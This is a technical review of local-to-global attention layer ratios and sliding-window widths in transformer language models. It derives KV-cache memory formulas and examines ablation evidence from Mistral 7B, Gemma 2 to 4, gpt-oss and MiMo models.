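# How Many Global Attention Layers, and How Wide a Window? Ablations of Local-to-Global Ratios in Transformers

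## Local layers, global layers and the two numbers that set the design

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Almost all such models are transformers, which pass the text so far through a few dozen layers and then output a probability for every possible next token. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. The computation for attention grows fastest as the text gets longer, because in standard attention every token can use information from every token before it.

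Many developers now build models in which most layers let a token attend only to a recent stretch of text, called the window, while the remaining layers keep the whole text within range. GPT-3 alternated the two kinds of layer in 2020, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) that do the same. Other developers restrict six out of every seven layers, some of them to windows of only 128 tokens. The two main design choices are the ratio of restricted to unrestricted layers and the width of the window. Developers have published experiments on both, with conflicting results.

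### How attention moves information

For each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which is a list of 2,880 numbers in both gpt-oss models. The vector starts out holding little more than the token's identity. Each layer reads it and adds what it has computed about that position. After the final layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to predict the next token.

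An attention layer computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the layer compares the query of i with the key of each position j that i may attend to:

a(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

The query and key vectors have dimension d. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The layer uses these weights to average the values v(j), multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at position i. For example, in "Rain fell on the old roof", if the query at "roof" matches the key at "old", the value at "old" gets a large weight, and the vector at "roof" then carries the information that the roof is old.

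A layer runs this computation in parallel in many units called heads, each with its own learned queries. The gpt-oss models have 64 heads per layer, each with an attention sink bias, a learned number in the softmax denominator that lets the head put little weight on every token.

The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. For a name on page 2 to influence a word on page 60, one attention layer must move that information the whole way, or several layers must move it in steps.

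### Two masks

A layer's mask determines which positions each token can attend to. Language models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A sliding-window mask also limits each token to the last W tokens. Here are both masks for a six-token sentence with W = 3. Each row represents the token that is attending, and an x marks a position it can attend to.

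```
             full causal mask        sliding window, W = 3
             1  2  3  4  5  6        1  2  3  4  5  6
1  Rain      x  .  .  .  .  .        x  .  .  .  .  .
2  fell      x  x  .  .  .  .        x  x  .  .  .  .
3  on        x  x  x  .  .  .        x  x  x  .  .  .
4  the       x  x  x  x  .  .        .  x  x  x  .  .
5  old       x  x  x  x  x  .        .  .  x  x  x  .
6  roof      x  x  x  x  x  x        .  .  .  x  x  x
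```

The masks are the same for the first three tokens. At "roof", the full mask still includes "Rain", while the window covers only "the", "old" and "roof". Stacked layers may still pass along the content of "Rain", window by window. The window saves little in a six-token sentence (15 marks instead of 21) but a lot in a long document. At 32,768 tokens, the full mask allows about 537 million pairs, and a window of 1,024 allows about 33 million.

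A layer with the sliding-window mask is a local layer, and a layer with the full causal mask is a global layer. The window size W includes the current token, though sources do not always count it consistently. The diagram in *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) shows a window of at most W tokens, but the text lets position i attend to positions i − W through i, which is W + 1 tokens. The local-to-global ratio, written r:1, is the number of local layers for each global layer. A 5:1 model repeats a pattern of five local layers followed by one global layer.

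### What the cache costs

To generate each new token, a model uses the keys and values of the tokens before it. These do not change once computed, so the model stores them in a KV cache. The cache grows with every token in every global layer, taking up memory that a server could use for other requests. Bainsla (2026), in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, ran Google's Gemma 4 31B on a single 80 GB processor. The weights left about 15 GiB for caches, and three requests of 32K tokens filled that space.

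The gpt-oss card gives enough detail to calculate the size of the KV cache. Each layer has 64 query heads, but groups of them share keys and values, so the layer stores only 8 sets, called KV heads. Each set has a key and a value of 64 numbers each, which makes 1,024 numbers per token per layer. At two bytes per number and the full context of 131,072 tokens, a version of gpt-oss-120b with all 36 layers global would need 9.7 GB for one request. In the real model, the 18 global layers need 4.8 GB and the 18 local layers, with W = 128, need about 5 MB in total.

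A local layer can stay this small because it never uses a key older than its window. Jiang and colleagues store the entry for position i in slot i mod W of a fixed-size buffer, so each new token overwrites the one that just left the window. Raschka, who catalogues open-weight architectures, points out that this limit on the number of tokens stored is separate from the saving from sharing KV heads, which reduces how much a layer stores for each token.

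The general formula follows in a few steps. Suppose every layer stores the same amount, c, for each token it keeps, and the context is T tokens long, with T at least W. Take one group of r local layers and one global layer. The global layer stores cT and each local layer stores cW, which makes c(T + rW) for the group. With all r + 1 layers global, the group would store c(1 + r)T. Dividing the one by the other gives the share of an all-global cache that the mixed model needs:

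share = (1 + rW/T) / (1 + r)

At T = 32,768 this works out as follows:

- 1:1 with W = 4096: (1 + 0.125) / 2 ≈ 0.56
- 3:1 with W = 1024: (1 + 0.094) / 4 ≈ 0.27
- 5:1 with W = 1024: (1 + 0.156) / 6 ≈ 0.19
- 5:1 with W = 128: (1 + 0.020) / 6 ≈ 0.17

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) provides figures for checking the formula. In a 2-billion-parameter model with a 32K-token context, the cache's memory overhead was 60% when every layer was global and less than 15% with a 3:1 local-to-global ratio and W = 1024. The formula would give about 16% for the second case.

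As T grows, the term rW/T shrinks towards zero and the share approaches 1/(1 + r), so at long contexts the ratio largely determines the cache size. At 32,768 tokens, moving from 3:1 to 5:1 with W = 1024 saves another 8% of the all-global cache, whereas cutting the window from 1024 to 128 at 5:1 saves a little over 2%. At 131,072 tokens, the shares for those two windows are almost the same, 0.173 and 0.167, so the choice between them is mostly about quality. Window size has more effect on memory at short contexts, where a wide window covers much of the text. With a 1:1 ratio, W = 4096 and a context of 8,192 tokens, the model still needs three quarters of the all-global cache.

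Local and global layers often store different amounts per token, contrary to the formula's assumption. In Gemma 4 31B, the local layers have 16 KV heads of 256 dimensions and the global layers have 4 of 512, so a local layer stores twice as much for each token it keeps. By Bainsla's count, one request of 32K tokens takes 2.68 GB in the ten global layers and 0.84 GB in the fifty local ones. The local layers therefore hold 24% of the cache, compared with 14% if the heads were equal, and a narrower window would save more than the formula suggests. But the local cache does not grow past 0.84 GB in longer contexts. At 256K tokens, the global layers would need about 21 GB, and the local layers would account for less than 4% of the total.

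The saving also depends on the software that serves the model. When Xiaomi began to offer its MiMo models, the serving framework it used kept the full cache for local layers too, which eliminated the saving. Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* reports that giving local and global layers separate memory pools increased cache capacity about sevenfold.

### Ablations, controls and tests

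A model's memory use can be calculated, but finding out whether the model gets worse when most of its layers are local takes an experiment. The usual one is an ablation, which changes one component and leaves the rest alone. To study the ratio of local to global layers, a team trains several models of the same size on the same data and varies only the ratio. One model should have only global layers, as a control. Without it, if a 3:1 model and a 7:1 model score the same, the team can't tell whether neither has lost anything or both have lost equally.

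The result also depends on what the team measures. Four measures come up again and again.

Perplexity measures how well the model predicts ordinary held-out text. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens that actually come next. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

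In the needle-in-a-haystack test (needle test), testers hide one fact in a long filler text and ask the model to return it. They vary the length of the filler and the depth of the fact within it, and the score is the percentage of correct answers.

RULER (Hsieh et al., 2024) extends the needle test into a set of synthetic tasks. Some hide several needles, while in others the model must trace a chain of variable assignments, aggregate words spread over the whole text, or answer questions with distracting passages around the answer. Testers report accuracy separately for each context length.

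MRCR (Vodrahalli et al., 2024) uses a long conversation that contains several similar items, such as poems on the same subject. The model has to reproduce one of them, identified by its order ("the third poem about rain"), and is scored on how closely its output matches the right text. An eight-needle version contains eight such items, so the model has to distinguish the right one from seven similar ones.

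Benchmark scores of released models cannot replace an ablation. Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B both have a 5:1 local-to-global ratio and W = 1024, yet Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives RULER scores at 128K tokens of 66.0 for Gemma 3 and 96.4 for Gemma 4. Since the ratio and window are the same, the 30-point difference must come from something else. The models differ in size, training and position encoding, among other things. On eight-needle MRCR at 128K, the score rises from 13.5 to 66.4, but Gemma 4 wrote out its reasoning before answering and Gemma 3 did not. Raschka, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, guesses that data and training recipe explain much of the improvement on general benchmarks, and notes that Google has released no ablation that would separate the causes.

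### Released designs, 2023 to 2026

The table gives the two numbers for some well-known open-weight models. Its last column applies the formula at 32,768 tokens, with equal storage per token in every layer, so it compares the layouts and not the actual memory use of the models. For Mistral 7B, which has no global layers, the share is simply W/T. (Gemma 2 has a context limit of 8,192 tokens, and its figure is there only for comparison.)

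| Model | Year | Ratio | W | Layers (local + global) | Share of all-global cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | all local | 4096 | 32 + 0 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 2024 | 1:1 | 4096 | 13 + 13, 21 + 21, 23 + 23 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | 5:1 | 1024 | groups of six, local layer first | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss (20b, 120b) | 2025 | 1:1 | 128 | 12 + 12, 18 + 18 | 0.50 |
| OLMo 3 (7B, 32B) | 2025 | 3:1 | 4096 | groups of four, global layer last | 0.34 |
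| MiMo-V2-Flash | 2026 | 4.3:1 | 128 | 39 + 9 | 0.19 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 2026 | 6:1 | 128 | 60 + 10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2026 | 4:1 | 512 | 28 + 7 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2026 | 5:1 | 512 | 35 + 7 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 (12B, 26B-A4B, 31B) | 2026 | 5:1 | 1024 | 40 + 8, 25 + 5, 50 + 10 | 0.19 |
| MiMo-V2.6 (Flash, Pro) | 2026 | 4.3:1, 6:1 | 128 | 39 + 9, 60 + 10 | 0.19, 0.15 |

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the total number of layers and states that local and global layers alternate, so the split listed here is inferred from those two facts. For Gemma 4, the layer totals and windows come from the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, which covers all five sizes, and the ratios come from the technical report. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the design as 5:1. The model has eight groups of six layers, but Xiaomi also made the first layer global to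 stabilise early training, which leaves 39 local layers and 9 global ones. If local and global layers have equal heads, this caps the saving at a factor of 5.3, slightly below the "nearly 6×" in the report. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) keeps the Flash model's layout and gives the larger Pro model the same 60 local and 10 global layers as MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

Models with narrower windows do not always have fewer global layers. The gpt-oss models have one of the narrowest windows in the table but need half of an all-global cache, because every second layer is global. Gemma 3 has a window eight times as wide but needs less than a fifth of an all-global cache. Developers also disagree on where to put the global layers. Gemma 3 starts with a local layer and MiMo with a global one, while Gemma 4 and *Olmo 3* (2025) both ensure that the last layer is global.

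The developers in the table have settled on different numbers, and there are at least four views of the evidence. One is that stacked windows are enough, since each local layer can carry information up to one window further. A second is that a model with only a few global layers loses almost no quality, so developers can raise the local-to-global ratio and narrow the window until the cache is small. A third is that very short windows work better than wide ones, because they leave everything distant to the global layers. A fourth is that a fixed pattern of layers loses retrieval ability, because it makes layers local without regard to which ones the model needs for finding distant facts.

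## The view that stacked windows are enough

The simplest way to keep the KV cache small is to have no global layers. Mistral AI did this in Mistral 7B, using W = 4096 in all 32 layers, and argued that such a model can still use text from far outside the window.

### How far information could travel

In the six-token sentence with W = 3, no local layer lets "roof" attend to "Rain", but three layers can still connect them. In the first layer, "on" attends to "Rain", so the vector at "on" can hold something about rain. In the second layer, "old" attends to "on", and in the third, "roof" attends to "old". Each extra layer extends this relay by another window.

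Mistral AI's *Announcing Mistral 7B* uses this argument to explain why higher layers have access to more of the past than the mask suggests. Jiang and colleagues state that information can move forward by up to k × W tokens after k layers. With 32 layers and W = 4096, that gives a theoretical span of about 131,000 tokens. If the window includes the current token, each layer adds W − 1 tokens and the exact reach is 32 × 4,095 = 131,040, which makes no practical difference.

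In return, the cache stops growing. In the model's fixed-size buffer, position 10,000 goes into slot 1,808 and overwrites position 5,904. Mistral 7B has 8 KV heads of 128 dimensions, so at two bytes per number the full buffer takes 0.54 GB across all layers, however long the text is. An all-global version would need 4.3 GB at 32K tokens, eight times as much, which matches the saving Jiang and colleagues report. They also split long prompts into chunks of W tokens, so the buffer stays the same size while the model processes them.

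They also report a twofold speed-up at 16K tokens after changes to two software libraries for attention. That is close to the speed-up expected from the masks. At 16,384 tokens, the full causal mask allows 134 million pairs, 2.3 times the 59 million that the window allows.

### The evidence that quality holds up

Jiang and colleagues say the eightfold saving leaves the model's quality unaffected, but they give no table to support this. Their paper has no all-global control, no comparison of window sizes and no long-context benchmark. It compares Mistral 7B with Meta's Llama models, and Mistral 7B beats the larger Llama 2 13B on every benchmark. But the models were trained differently, so, as with Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the windows.

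The benchmarks are also a poor test of whether a model can use distant text. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, cut the window of several released models to 64 tokens in every layer, without retraining. Four of the 64 were the first tokens of the text, where models tend to put surplus attention and which they need to work properly. Mistral 7B fell from 81.2 to 80.6 on HellaSwag and rose slightly on PIQA and WinoGrande. Jiang and colleagues used all three of these commonsense tests. If a window of 60 recent tokens is enough for them, good scores on them at W = 4096 don't show whether a model can use distant text. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with longer prompts, fell further, from 62.5 to 56.3.

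The paper also lists a context length of 8,192 tokens, exactly two windows. For the first 4,096 tokens of a text, a local layer with W = 4096 computes the same thing as a global one. At the end of a full context, the last token can attend directly to half the text, and information from the rest can reach it in two hops. This is the best case for the view that stacked windows are enough, because the model needs a relay of only two steps and has 32 layers in which to make them. The figure of 131,000 tokens, by contrast, assumes a relay through all 32 layers without loss.

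### Xiao's reply: dilution and decay

Guangxuan Xiao disputed that assumption in 2025, in MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*. Xiao argued that the useful range of a stack of L local layers is of order W, not L × W, whatever the depth. *LT2* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers several times, contains a formal version of the claim, and the blog post *what i've been reading* (2025) goes through the steps. The argument has two parts, one about averaging and one about the residual stream.

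The first part assumes that each layer spreads its attention evenly over the window. After one layer, each of the last W tokens has an influence of 1/W on the current position. Every further layer averages over W positions that are already averages. If P(ℓ, d) is the influence of a token d positions back after ℓ layers, then

P(ℓ, d) = (1/W) × [P(ℓ − 1, d) + P(ℓ − 1, d − 1) + … + P(ℓ − 1, d − W + 1)]

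The same equation describes a random walk in which each step is equally likely to have any length from 0 to W − 1. After many steps, the distance covered follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.29 × W × √ℓ. Both *LT2* and the blog post take twice this figure, 0.58 × W × √ℓ, as the effective range, so quadrupling the depth only doubles the range. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) compares this to an older finding that deep convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring inputs layer by layer, use only a small part of their theoretical range in practice.

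However, 0.58 × W × √ℓ is the width of the bell curve, whose centre moves back from the current token by about half a window per layer. With Mistral 7B's dimensions, the curve would be centred 65,500 tokens back, with a standard deviation of 6,700 tokens. Influence therefore still travels, but averaging blurs it. Even the token at the peak of the curve would contribute only about one part in 17,000, far too little to recover a single name or number.

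The case for a short range rests on the second part. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, most of the old vector survives. Xiao models this as a weighted average:

new vector = α × old vector + (1 − α) × attention output

*LT2* gives 0.9 to 0.99 as typical values of α in trained models. Information that stays at its own position keeps the large share α, while information that moves to another position has to pass through the small share 1 − α. To cover a distance d, it must do so at least d/W times, rounded up. This leads to the bound

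influence at distance d ≤ C × (1 − α)^⌈d/W⌉

where C is a constant. With α = 0.95, the power on the right is 0.05 after one window, 0.0025 after two and 0.000125 after three, as *Stacking SWA Notes*, a short summary of Xiao's post, works out. If anything below 1% counts as lost, the range is

W × ln(100) / ln(1 / (1 − α))

or about 1.5 windows for α = 0.95 and 2 windows for α = 0.9. The number of layers does not appear in the formula.

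### The argument with Mistral 7B's numbers

The bound is looser than it looks because C depends on the depth. A signal that needs two hops can make them at any two of the 32 layers, so the contributions of 496 possible routes add up. Under Xiao's assumptions, with α = 0.95, each layer moves 5% of the signal, so the number of hops follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 32 × 0.05 = 1.6. Each hop covers half a window on average, so the average distance is 0.8 windows, or about 3,300 tokens.

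| Distance back | (1 − α)^(d/W) | Share of total influence from beyond that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens (1 window) | 5% | 32% |
| 8,192 tokens (2 windows) | 0.25% | 6.7% |
| 12,288 tokens (3 windows) | 0.0125% | 0.8% |
| 16,384 tokens (4 windows) | 0.0006% | 0.07% |

On these assumptions, 99% of the influence comes from the last three windows, which is twice the range that the short formula gives but less than a tenth of the theoretical 32 windows. The average distance grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the claim that depth makes no difference is also wrong. But each additional layer adds only about 100 tokens to the average distance, whereas under the k × W argument, each layer adds 4,096 tokens to the reach.

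### Where a trained model could do better

Both assumptions describe an average layer, but a trained model can depart from them. If a query matches one key much better than all the others, softmax gives that token nearly all the weight, so its information is barely mixed with that of other tokens. Such heads in successive layers could carry a fact intact across many windows.

The fixed residual weight is also a simplification, and *LT2* calls it a tractable proxy. Apart from normalisation, a real layer adds its output to the residual stream without shrinking the existing contents by a fixed factor. The vector has thousands of dimensions (4,096 in Mistral 7B), and a fact may take up only a few of them. A fact can make up five per cent of the vector's length and still be easy for the next layer to read, because the layer's learned matrices can pick out those dimensions and amplify them.

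In a causal model, though, even a sharp relay can't choose which facts to pass on based on a question at the end of the document, because the vectors of earlier tokens can't depend on later ones. Those vectors have to carry forward every fact that might be needed to answer a later question, and each has limited capacity. Training on one narrow task removes much of this difficulty, since the model can learn which kind of fact to pass on. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models build such relays and how long the relays get.

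### Tests with windows in every layer

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INTRA*, ran a direct test on Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model that Meta trained with global attention throughout. They put sliding windows in all 32 layers, with three different widths, and then adapted the model using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The model learned to match the outputs of its own all-global version. Training ran for 1,200 steps on 400 blocks of 16,384 tokens each, and the data was 60% conversations, 25% synthetic retrieval examples and 15% plain text. The added matrices had about 0.5% as many parameters as the model, and a run took about an hour on eight processors.

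The needle test placed the fact at nine depths. Scoring was fairly lenient, because the model received the correct earlier tokens of the answer when predicting each next token. An all-global control with the same adaptation averaged 1.000 over contexts from 4K to 32K.

| Window in all 32 layers | Theoretical reach | Score at 4K | Score at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 575 | 18,400 | 0.111 | 0.000 |
| 2048 | 65,500 | 0.556 | 0.000 |
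| 4096 | 131,000 | 1.000 | 0.111 |

The perfect score at 4K is not evidence either way about relays, since a 4,096-token window covers the whole text. At 32K, the same model found one needle in nine, although its theoretical reach was four times the length of the text.

The scores fit an even stronger reading, that the models retrieved only what the final window contained. With nine depths, a score of 0.111 means one needle retrieved and 0.556 means five. If the depths ran in even steps from 10% to 90% of the text, a window of 575 tokens in a 4K text would cover only the last needle, and a window of 2,048 would cover the last five. In a 32K text, a window of 4,096 would cover one needle and the narrower windows none. All six scores in the table match these counts. A short relay could still have gone unnoticed, because the nearest needle outside any window would have been 1.2 window lengths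 from the end of the text.

A second experiment by Xia and colleagues varied the attention in only four of the 32 layers. The other 28 kept windows of 575 tokens, plus access to the first 64 tokens of the text. The mean needle score was 0.028 when the four layers also used windows and 1.000 when they were global, a local-to-global ratio of 7:1. It was 0.923 when they used a sparse pattern that let each token attend to every second block of 256 tokens across the whole text. A configuration that relied on wider windows instead scored 0.222, although it computed almost twice as many query-key pairs as the sparse pattern.

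This is strong evidence against relying on a relay in a converted model, but the adaptation was brief. In *PowerAttention*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the relay with more training. They restricted each layer of the 28-layer Qwen2-7B to a window of about 2K tokens plus the first 256 tokens. They continued pretraining for a billion tokens, then fine-tuned the model on the test task, finding a passkey in filler text. The training texts grew in stages from 4K to 32K tokens.

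The model retrieved passkeys well in texts of up to 12K tokens. Its scores fell at 16K, and at 32K it could not find any passkey placed in the first 16K. Chen and colleagues estimate that the signal fades to almost nothing after about six layers. A reach of six windows is much longer than Xiao's formula allows, so training on the task evidently helped. But it is far short of the 28 windows in the k × W argument, which would have more than covered the 32K text.

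They also tested whether the number of hops caused the failure. In their alternative design, a token attends to a shorter recent window and to blocks at power-of-two distances, so information can cross 32K tokens in a few large jumps. After the same fine-tuning, this model found passkeys throughout the 32K texts. Since both models had the same training data and attended to the same number of tokens, the sliding-window model most likely failed because information had to pass through too many hops.

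Some relaying happens even without further training. When Chen and colleagues applied the sliding window to the unmodified Qwen2-7B, a simple classifier that read the final layer's vectors in the last block of a 16K text identified the passkey 48% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing among the six possible words. The classifiers also showed passkey information spreading forward through the layers at a steady rate, as the k × W argument predicts. However, the model itself did not retrieve the passkey effectively.

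Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues found a similar partial effect in Llama-3.1-8B, again without retraining. In 4K-token texts, a 512-token window covers the last eighth of the text, but the model found 19% to 23% of needles, depending on the task. With a 128-token window, which covers 3% of the text, it found 9% to 17%. If the needles were spread evenly through the text, these scores correspond to reaching back roughly 1.5 to 5.5 windows. The original model, with all its layers global, found nearly every needle. It scored 98.9 on a selection of RULER tasks, compared with 24.5 when using 512-token windows.

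The experiments put the useful range between one window and about six. Xiao's estimate has the right order of magnitude, even though its assumptions are crude and the formula underestimates the range for a model trained on the task. These experiments can't show how a model would do with only local layers from the start of pretraining, as Mistral 7B had, because Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B both learned to retrieve with global layers before losing them. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization*, a study mainly about combining windows with recurrent layers, does include a purely sliding-window model as a baseline.

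### What Mistral AI did next

Mistral AI dropped the sliding window in the next version of the same model. *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2* lists three changes from version 0.1: a context of 32K tokens instead of 8K, a new setting for the position encoding, and no sliding-window attention. The longer context would have spanned eight of the old windows instead of two, which is beyond the range that Chen and colleagues reached even with training on the task. By removing the window, Mistral AI gave up the eightfold cache saving that Jiang and colleagues had advertised for 32K tokens.

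The list does not include a reason for the change, and because three things changed at once, comparing the two versions would not isolate the effect of the window. Still, the company with the most experience of the design accepted the memory use of a full cache once its model had to handle longer texts. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Xiaomi kept the sliding window in their later open-weight models, but put global layers between the local ones.

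## The view that a few global layers cost almost nothing

Google DeepMind's Gemma models mix local and global attention layers. Half the layers are local in Gemma 2. In Gemma 3, five out of six are local, and the window is a quarter as wide. Gemma 4's larger models keep Gemma 3's ratio and window width. This design reflects the view that most attention is local, so a model needs only a few layers that can attend to the whole text. On this view, making the rest local saves most of the KV cache memory with almost no loss in quality.

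A few global layers may be enough because most heads hardly use distant tokens, so a sliding window would take little from them. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026), a paper on shrinking the caches of trained models, finds that compressing some heads much more than others works better than compressing all heads equally. It attributes this to many heads specialising in nearby text, even in all-global models, while a small number carry the long-range dependencies. A model trained with the mixed pattern from the start can also develop its long-range heads in the global layers, where they can attend to distant tokens.

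The same paper tests Gemma 3 12B by compressing only the caches of its few global layers, leaving the local layers alone. If those few layers had to handle all the long-range attention that a full stack of global layers handles, their caches should be dense with information and hard to compress. They needed only slightly milder compression than the caches of two all-global models.

Xia and colleagues' conversion of Llama-3.1-8B also supports the view, since four global layers were enough for a perfect needle score. But a needle test requires only a single lookup, and the Gemma reports contain broader evidence.

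### Gemma 2: a window narrowed after training

Gemma 2's local layers use a window of W = 4096 in a context of only 8,192 tokens. Even over a full context, a local layer drops only a quarter of the query-key pairs that a global layer uses, so a large loss from this design would be surprising.

Google DeepMind did not publish a test of Gemma 2's 1:1 ratio against an all-global control or another ratio. The Gemma 2 ablations compare distillation (training a model to match a larger model's predictions) with ordinary training, shared KV heads with separate ones, deep networks with wide ones, and different prompt formats.

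In one test, Google DeepMind narrowed the local layers' window in the trained 9B model at inference time and measured perplexity on a validation set. Perplexity was 1.63 at W = 4096, 1.63 at 2048 and 1.64 at 1024.

This is different from training a model with a narrow window. The 9B model learned its weights with a 4,096-token window. If a head had learned to fetch something from 3,000 tokens back, the cut removes that token and the head can't adapt. A model trained with W = 1024 could have learned to fetch it in a global layer instead, so the test may overstate the harm of a narrow window. It could also understate the harm, because the model keeps what it learned from wide windows during training, and a model trained without them might have learned less. Google DeepMind presents the result as advice for people who run the model, who can narrow the window to make it slightly faster.

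The test's design also limits how much the number could have changed. Half the layers stayed global, so 21 layers could still attend directly to every token between 1,024 and 4,096 positions back. Narrowing the window also changes nothing for the first 1,024 tokens of a text. The table does not give the length of the validation texts, and if many were short, the average could hardly have changed.

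The unit is also unclear. Another table in the Gemma 2 report gives perplexities of 23, 19 and 17 for models with 200 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters, and 21, 17 and 15 for distilled versions. A drop from 15 to 1.63 between 1 and 9 billion parameters is hard to believe, since a perplexity of 1.63 would mean the model was almost certain of most tokens. The 1.63 may be the average loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. In that case the perplexity is e^1.63, about 5.1, and rises to about 5.2 at W = 1024. The validation sets may also differ between the two tables.

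### Gemma 3: ratios up to 7:1

The Google DeepMind report on Gemma 3 is the main evidence for this view, because it varies both the ratio and the window. Its results appear in plots without tables, so readers can only estimate the numbers from the axes.

The ratio plot covers models with 2 and 9 billion parameters at local-to-global ratios of 1:1, 3:1, 5:1 and 7:1. It shows changes in perplexity around zero, on an axis marked at −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Google DeepMind describes the impact as minimal even at 7:1. If these are true perplexities on the same scale as the 15 to 23 in the Gemma 2 report, a change of 0.1 is below one per cent, and a twentieth of the gain from distillation in that report. If they are losses labelled as perplexity, as the 1.63 may be, a change of 0.1 would change perplexity by about ten per cent.

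The plot begins at 1:1, so it shows only that raising the share of local layers from half to seven-eighths makes little difference. It would not show any loss between an all-global model and a 1:1 model. Google DeepMind also does not state the window size for this test, and a high ratio does less harm when the window is wide. At W = 4096, a local layer covers an entire 4,096-token text, so the ratio has no effect.

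The window plot covers two models with 2 billion parameters, one at 1:1 and one at 3:1, with windows of 512, 1024, 2048 and 4096 tokens. Its axis is even finer, with marked values that span only 0.03. Google DeepMind concludes that the window can shrink significantly without affecting perplexity. LearnOpenCV's *Gemma 3*, a tutorial that goes through the plots, reports a slight loss for the 3:1 model at W = 512. The tutorial contains errors elsewhere (it describes four out of five layers as local, for example), so this reading needs some caution. But a loss there would make sense, because narrow windows should hurt more when fewer global layers can compensate.

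The report's ratios are easy to misread because their order varies. The text and the legend of the window plot put the local number first, as in "L:G=3:1", but the same ratio is written as 1:3 in the plot's caption and in the memory comparison. Both mean three local layers for each global one. If the ratio were reversed, the cache formula would give 76% of an all-global cache at W = 1024, far more than Google DeepMind measured.

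The table lists which combinations the plots cover.

| Measurement | Model size | Ratios | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity against ratio | 2B, 9B | 1:1, 3:1, 5:1, 7:1 | not stated |
| Perplexity against window | 2B | 1:1, 3:1 | 512, 1024, 2048, 4096 |
| Cache memory at 32K tokens | 2B | all-global, 1:1, 3:1 | 1024, 4096 |
| Cache memory against context length | 2B | all-global, 5:1 | 1024 |
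| Perplexity against context length | 4B, 12B, 27B | 5:1 | 1024 |

Google DeepMind reports comparing the released design, 5:1 with W = 1024, with an all-global model only on memory. The ratio plot compares quality, but its window is unstated, so it may not include the released design. If the window was 1024, Google DeepMind tested the released combination against other ratios at two model sizes. If it was 4096, as in Gemma 2, the evidence for the combination is two separate results, that 5:1 was harmless with a wide window and that W = 1024 was harmless at 3:1. It is a reasonable guess that the combination is harmless too, but this assumes that the two changes don't make each other worse, and the possible loss at 3:1 with W = 512 hints that at some point they do.

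All the ablation models handled only text, while the released models from 4B upwards also process images. Google DeepMind does not explain why it stopped at 5:1 when 7:1 looked almost as good. By the formula, with W = 1024 at 32K tokens, a 7:1 model's cache would have been 15% the size of an all-global model's, compared with 19% for 5:1.

### How much memory the design saves

The memory saving is the easiest part of the case to check. Google DeepMind reports overheads for the 2B model of 60% for the all-global version and less than 15% at 3:1. These percentages fit much better as the size of the cache relative to the weights than as shares of the total memory in use, which is how LearnOpenCV reads them. If the cache made up 60% of the total, it would be one and a half times as large as the weights. The 3:1 model would reduce it to 41% of the weights, or 29% of the new total, which is about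 twice the reported figure.

The dimensions of Gemma 2 2B support this reading. That model has 26 layers, each with 4 KV heads of 256 dimensions, so an all-global cache at 32,768 tokens would hold 1.74 billion numbers. The model has 2.61 billion parameters. If both use the same number of bytes per value, the overhead is 67%, close to the 60% in the Gemma 3 report. Multiplying the reported 60% by the share from the cache formula gives an estimate for each design in the comparison:

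| Design | Share of all-global cache | Estimated overhead |
|---|---|---|
| All-global | 1.00 | 60% |
| 1:1, W = 4096 | 0.56 | 34% |
| 1:1, W = 1024 | 0.52 | 31% |
| 3:1, W = 4096 | 0.34 | 21% |
| 3:1, W = 1024 | 0.27 | 16% |

The last estimate is slightly above the reported "less than 15%". Part of the gap may come from rounding the pattern to whole layers. A stack of 26 layers has six groups of four layers, with two left over. If both are local, the estimate falls to 15.3%.

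Another plot shows cache size from 1K to 128K tokens for an all-global 2B model and one with a 5:1 local-to-global ratio and W = 1024. At 1,024 tokens the formula gives no saving, because the window covers the whole text. The all-global cache is 2.7 times as large as the 5:1 cache at 4K, 5.2 times at 32K and 5.8 times at 128K, and the factor cannot exceed 6. With the dimensions of Gemma 2 2B and one byte per number, the all-global cache would take 7.0 GB at 128K and the 5:1 cache would take 1.2 GB.

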